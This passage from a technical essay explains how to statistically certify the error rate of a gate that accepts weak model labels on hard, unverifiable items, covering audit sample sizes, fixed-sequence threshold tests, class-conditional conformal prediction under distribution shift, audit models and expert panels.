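In the best case, 29 checked labels are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error among accepted hard items is below 10%. The user draws 29 items at random from the hard items whose weak labels the gate accepts, and pays someone to find the true answers. The best case is that all 29 weak labels are right, which would have a probability of at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, if the error were 10% or more.

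This calculation uses no verifiable items, scores or divergences, so it works however far apart the two piles are. It also works when the sample contains mistakes. A user who finds E mistakes in n checked labels can certify an error below α if a gate with an error of exactly α would produce E or fewer mistakes at most 5% of the time. Certification therefore requires 46 checks if one label is wrong and 61 if two are.

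*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test to plan audits, because the test also gives the chance that an audit of a given size will succeed. The table shows this chance for a 10% target and two possible true error rates.

| Labels checked | Mistakes allowed | Chance of passing, true error 1% | Chance of passing, true error 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 75% | 23% |
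| 46 | 1 | 92% | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 98% | 41% |
| 179 | 11 | almost 100% | 80% |

Passing an audit of 29 labels is therefore uncertain unless the gate's true error is far below its target. If the true error is 9%, the gate needs an audit of more than 5,000 labels to have an 80% chance of passing. Stricter targets also require more checks. Even if the audit finds no mistakes, certifying an error below 5% takes 59 checks, and certifying one below 1% takes 299.

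The user has to choose a row before checking any labels. Someone who checks 29 labels, continues to 46 after one mistake and then to 61 after a second gives a bad gate three chances to pass. A gate with a 10% error rate would then have a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%.

In the tier example, a joint KL budget large enough to include the visible shift could guarantee only that tier A's error is at most 33%. A planned audit of 46 labels from that tier would probably certify an error below 10% if the true rate is still 1%. If the rate has risen to 5%, the user would need about 179 labels.

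### Sampling from what the gate accepts

The checked labels must be a random sample of the accepted hard items. Suppose the gate accepts tiers A and B, and the error rates on untested patches are the less favourable ones, 5% in tier A and 25% in tier B. Then 16.7% of the accepted labels are wrong, and a random sample of 29 has a 0.5% chance of containing no mistakes. If the reviewers choose all 29 from tier A because those patches are easier to check, that chance rises to 23%, and the checked items are again easier than the items they are meant to represent.

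For the same reason, reviewers can't replace a patch they can't judge with an easier one. To keep the guarantee, the user has to count every unresolved item as a mistake. If reviewers leave a tenth of the accepted items unresolved, no sample size can reliably certify an error rate below 10%.

If reviewers overlook a fifth of the wrong labels, a true error of 10% looks like 8%, and the smallest audit grows from 29 to 36 checks. Sampling from the whole hard pile is valid but wasteful, because Tier A contains a quarter of the untested patches and the user would have to draw about 116 patches to get 29 from that tier.

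The gate's threshold must not depend on the labels that certify it. Trying ten thresholds and keeping the best requires a correction. Dividing the 5% risk equally among them raises the smallest audit to 51 labels for each threshold. Priye and colleagues avoid this cost with a fixed sequence of tests:

1. List the thresholds from strictest to loosest before collecting the labels.
2. Test each one in that order, at the full 5% level.
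3. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one on the list, which happens at most 5% of the time, however long the list is. In the tier example, the list is tier A, then tiers A and B together. A random sample of 70 labels from both tiers contains about 29 from tier A, and the combined test allows two mistakes. Even under the favourable rates, where the combined error is 6.25%, the chance of so few mistakes is only 18%. A sample of this size could certify tier A but would usually fail to certify the two tiers together.

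Separate guarantees for groups of items, such as programming languages, multiply the number of labels needed. Priye and colleagues calculate that, if the true error is 5%, an 80% chance of certifying each group takes 287 labels per group with five groups. With fifty groups, it takes 450 per group, or 22,500 in total.

### Why source labels cannot do the same job

Unlabelled hard items set no upper limit on the divergence, as the four possible accuracies for the untested patches showed. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a consequence of this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They require 90% coverage of each true label separately, so that high coverage on a common label cannot offset failures on a rare one. A rule can always achieve this by returning every label, but any rule that relies only on labelled source items and unlabelled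 target items, however many of each, must sometimes return larger sets than necessary.

The proof compares two possible target distributions that produce the same observable data. Suppose the small model is very confident that a certain 20% of the untested patches are correct. In the first case, it is right about all of them, and the only faulty patches are a different 10% of the untested patches. In the second case, that 10% is still faulty, and so are all the patches the model was confident about.

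Faulty patches then make up 30% of the pile, so a rule that covers 90% of them can miss only 3% of the pile. The confident group makes up 20% of the pile, so the rule must include "faulty" in the sets for at least 17 of those 20 percentage points. Because the rule cannot distinguish this case from the first, it produces the same sets in both. In the first case, the gate therefore withholds at least 17% of all untested patches, even though the weak labels on those patches are all correct.

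Han and colleagues' remedy is to label target items and set a threshold for each class from their scores. With K classes, a 90% target and an overall failure risk of δ, a finite threshold requires m labels per class, where

0.9ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K).

This is the same kind of inequality that gave 29, with the risk divided among the classes. At δ = 0.05, it requires 42 labels per class for two classes and 74 for sixty. Rare classes require more checking. If a fifth of the untested patches are faulty, reviewers must check about 210 random patches to find 42 faulty ones. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling an average of 91 items per class still left 59% of the thresholds infinite.

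A finite threshold can still be much stricter than necessary. Han and colleagues show that placing every threshold within ε of its correct value takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. This is because random variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, and two score distributions that differ by about ε look alike until the variation is smaller than that difference. With two classes, their simplest formula gives about 3,500 labels per class to keep coverage within five points of the target, and about 14,000 to keep it within 2.5 points. An exact calculation gives smaller numbers, but they grow at the same rate.

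In their experiments, a small target sample could do worse than a large source sample. They calibrated a classifier of 60 human actions on recordings of some people (the source) and applied it to others (the target), then measured coverage in the weakest tenth of the classes. Source thresholds gave 79.3% coverage with about 4.6 actions per set, while calibrating on 19 target labels per action gave 75.7% with about 7.0 actions per set. Target calibration did better than source calibration only from around 42 labels per action, or 2,520 in total.

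The version with a high-confidence guarantee produced even larger sets. At 79 labels per action, its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, and at 149 they were 2.25 times as large. These increases come from protecting 60 classes at once. A trainer who needs only one error rate for one gate can use far fewer labels.

### Using some of the labels to improve the gate

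Checked labels from the hard side can also train the gate to recognise where the weak labeller fails. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) combines an existing model with a small set of labelled target items.

1. Split the labelled target items at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, record whether the existing model's answer was right. Train a second model, called the audit model, to predict this from the item's features and signals such as the existing model's confidence.
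3. Give the existing model's answer the probability that the audit model predicts for its being right, and give the other answer the rest.
4. Compute nonconformity scores from these probabilities on the second half, and set an ordinary conformal threshold.

Overall coverage on target items meets its goal under any shift, because the second half comes from the target distribution. A variant groups items by predicted reliability and guarantees coverage within each group. For groups defined by true reliability, the guaranteed coverage drops by (1 + α) times the share of all items that are misplaced, divided by the group's share of all items. If 2% of all items are on the wrong side of a boundary and the unreliable group contains 20% of all items, guaranteed coverage in that group falls from 90% to 79%.

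The researchers tested this on simulated data with five classes, where the shift made the labels of some items inherently uncertain. The table shows results for 1,000 target labels and a 90% target. Hard items are those the existing model gets right at most half the time.

| Method | Coverage of hard items | Labels per set, hard | Labels per set, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold on target items | 44.8% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
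| Model retrained on target items | 67.6% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Probabilities from the audit model | 84.0% | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Coverage within reliability groups | 90.2% | 4.3 | 1.4 |

All four methods had overall coverage close to 90%, so the ordinary threshold offset its failures on hard items by covering almost all the easy ones. The grouped version reached its target on hard items by returning, on average, 4.3 of the five possible labels, so a gate would withhold nearly all of these items. The audit model therefore helps the gate reject labels it should not accept, but it does not make more hard labels usable.

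With only 200 target labels, the grouped version covered 74.1% of hard items. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues say their main limitation is depending on a good audit model, and that having to split scarce labels makes this worse. Rare mistakes are a particular problem. If 1% of untested patches contain a bug that the small model always overlooks, 250 training labels will include only two or three examples of it.

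A trainer could use the audit model's predictions as the gate's confidence and certify the result on a separate random sample. Priye and colleagues separate planning from certification in this way, so a flaw in the planning affects how many labels the gate accepts but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

### Which shifts need fresh labels

Priye and colleagues compared two kinds of shift on requests to a virtual assistant, some of which were outside its scope. The gate was supposed to be right on at least 90% of the requests it answered, but when they raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, the old gate was right on only 75.3%.

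Reweighting the old calibration data with the exact weights fixed this. The gate's answers were correct 93.5% of the time, but it answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of its answers were correct, still below the target.

The second shift left the requests unchanged and turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting can't correct for a conditional shift like this one. At a severity of 5%, fresh labels brought the gate back to 91.3% correct, but it then answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, fresh labels produced no certificate in any repetition. This was probably the right outcome, since a gate can't keep its error below 10% when about a tenth of its most confident answers are wrong.

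Spot checks that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases. An audit's guarantee covers only the pile that was sampled, so a new labeller or a new source of patches requires a new sample.

Even without a shift, a certificate may cover few items. A 14-billion-parameter model chose the right software function to call 83% of the time. Priye and colleagues could certify a gate that accepted 79% of its calls at a 20% error target, but only 17% at a 10% target. For a content moderation model that was right 89% of the time, the gate accepted 97% of decisions at the 10% target.

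### Estimating the budget instead of the error

Ai and Ren suggest another use for a few labelled target items, which is to estimate an upper bound on ρ for their robust method. Their theorem requires the estimate to be independent of the calibration and test data, and at least as large as the conditional divergence for every kind of item.

For a single gate, converting the error bound into a KL budget and back gains nothing. If 29 checks in tier A find no mistakes, the error there is below 9.8% with 95% confidence. If the error on tested patches is exactly 1%, this bound corresponds to a KL budget of 0.140, which converts back to an error of 9.8%.

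Going through the budget loosens the error bound when the tested error is itself an estimate. Five mistakes among 500 tested patches are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.1%. The lower rate makes the shift larger, so we must assume it to set a safe budget, which is then 0.226. To convert that budget back safely, we must assume the higher rate, and the guaranteed error bound becomes about 17%. The direct count still gives 9.8% because it doesn't use the tested patches.

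A budget for every threshold would need a limit on the distance between whole score distributions. For KL divergence, no sample is enough to set that limit without further assumptions, because a single unseen kind of score makes the divergence infinite. Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is easier to estimate, but getting within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 740 hard labels, even if the distribution of verifiable scores is known exactly. Someone with that many hard scores could set the conformal threshold directly from them, and nine are enough to do that at a 90% target.

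Estimating ρ makes more sense when the checked items and the target items come from different sets of hard items. A user might check 200 untested patches from ten projects and apply the resulting budget to a hundred other projects. This is safe only if the hundred projects have shifted no further than the ten, so the user still relies on an assumption, but has some evidence for it.

### When nobody can find the true answer

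If nobody can check the hard items at any price, this route is closed. A larger budget for reviewers does not help, and the user has to go back to assuming a divergence. Often, though, the truth is out of reach for only some of the items. If a share s of the accepted items can be checked and the error among them is at most u, then without any assumption about the rest,

error among accepted labels ≤ s · u + (1 − s).

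With s = 80% and u = 5%, the limit is 24%. To certify an error below 10%, more than 90% of the accepted items must be checkable, even if the gate makes no mistakes on them. A substitute for the true labels is therefore useful to the extent that it covers nearly all items, or that the items it covers resemble those it misses.

Some answers can be checked later. A forecast resolves on a known date, so a random sample of forecasts is as good as any other audit once those dates have passed. Untested patches are harder to check this way because some faults cause a visible failure within a year but others go unnoticed. A patch without reported problems may be correct or may contain the kind of fault that people overlook, so counting it as correct would underestimate the error. The user may also have replaced the labeller by the time the answers arrive.

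Expert panels can check some labels that could not otherwise be checked. If three experts need a day each to settle one patch, the smallest audit takes 87 expert-days and the audit of 179 labels takes 537. This may be practical for a gate that will accept millions of labels, but the certificate covers only agreement with the panel. If the experts overlook half of the wrong labels because the same arguments persuade them and the labeller, a true error of 10% looks like 5%, and the audit needs 59 checks without disagreement instead of 29. Measuring how much the experts overlook would require the correct labels, which are unavailable. Panels are more convincing where extra time and expertise reliably settle the question than where experts still disagree after a long discussion.

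The third substitute is a set of hard items whose answers the user knows but hides from the labeller. These could be patches whose tests the user withholds, or untested patches into which someone has inserted a fault. The first group comes from the verifiable pile, so hiding the tests doesn't reduce the easy-to-hard shift. The second group really is untested, but the inserted faults represent only those that people know how to invent. A labeller that catches 95% of inserted faults may miss most natural ones.

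Items with inserted faults are more useful for rejecting a gate than for approving one. If the small model confidently accepts many of the faults, it has a weakness that the tested patches did not reveal. But catching them all would not bound its error on the remaining untested patches.
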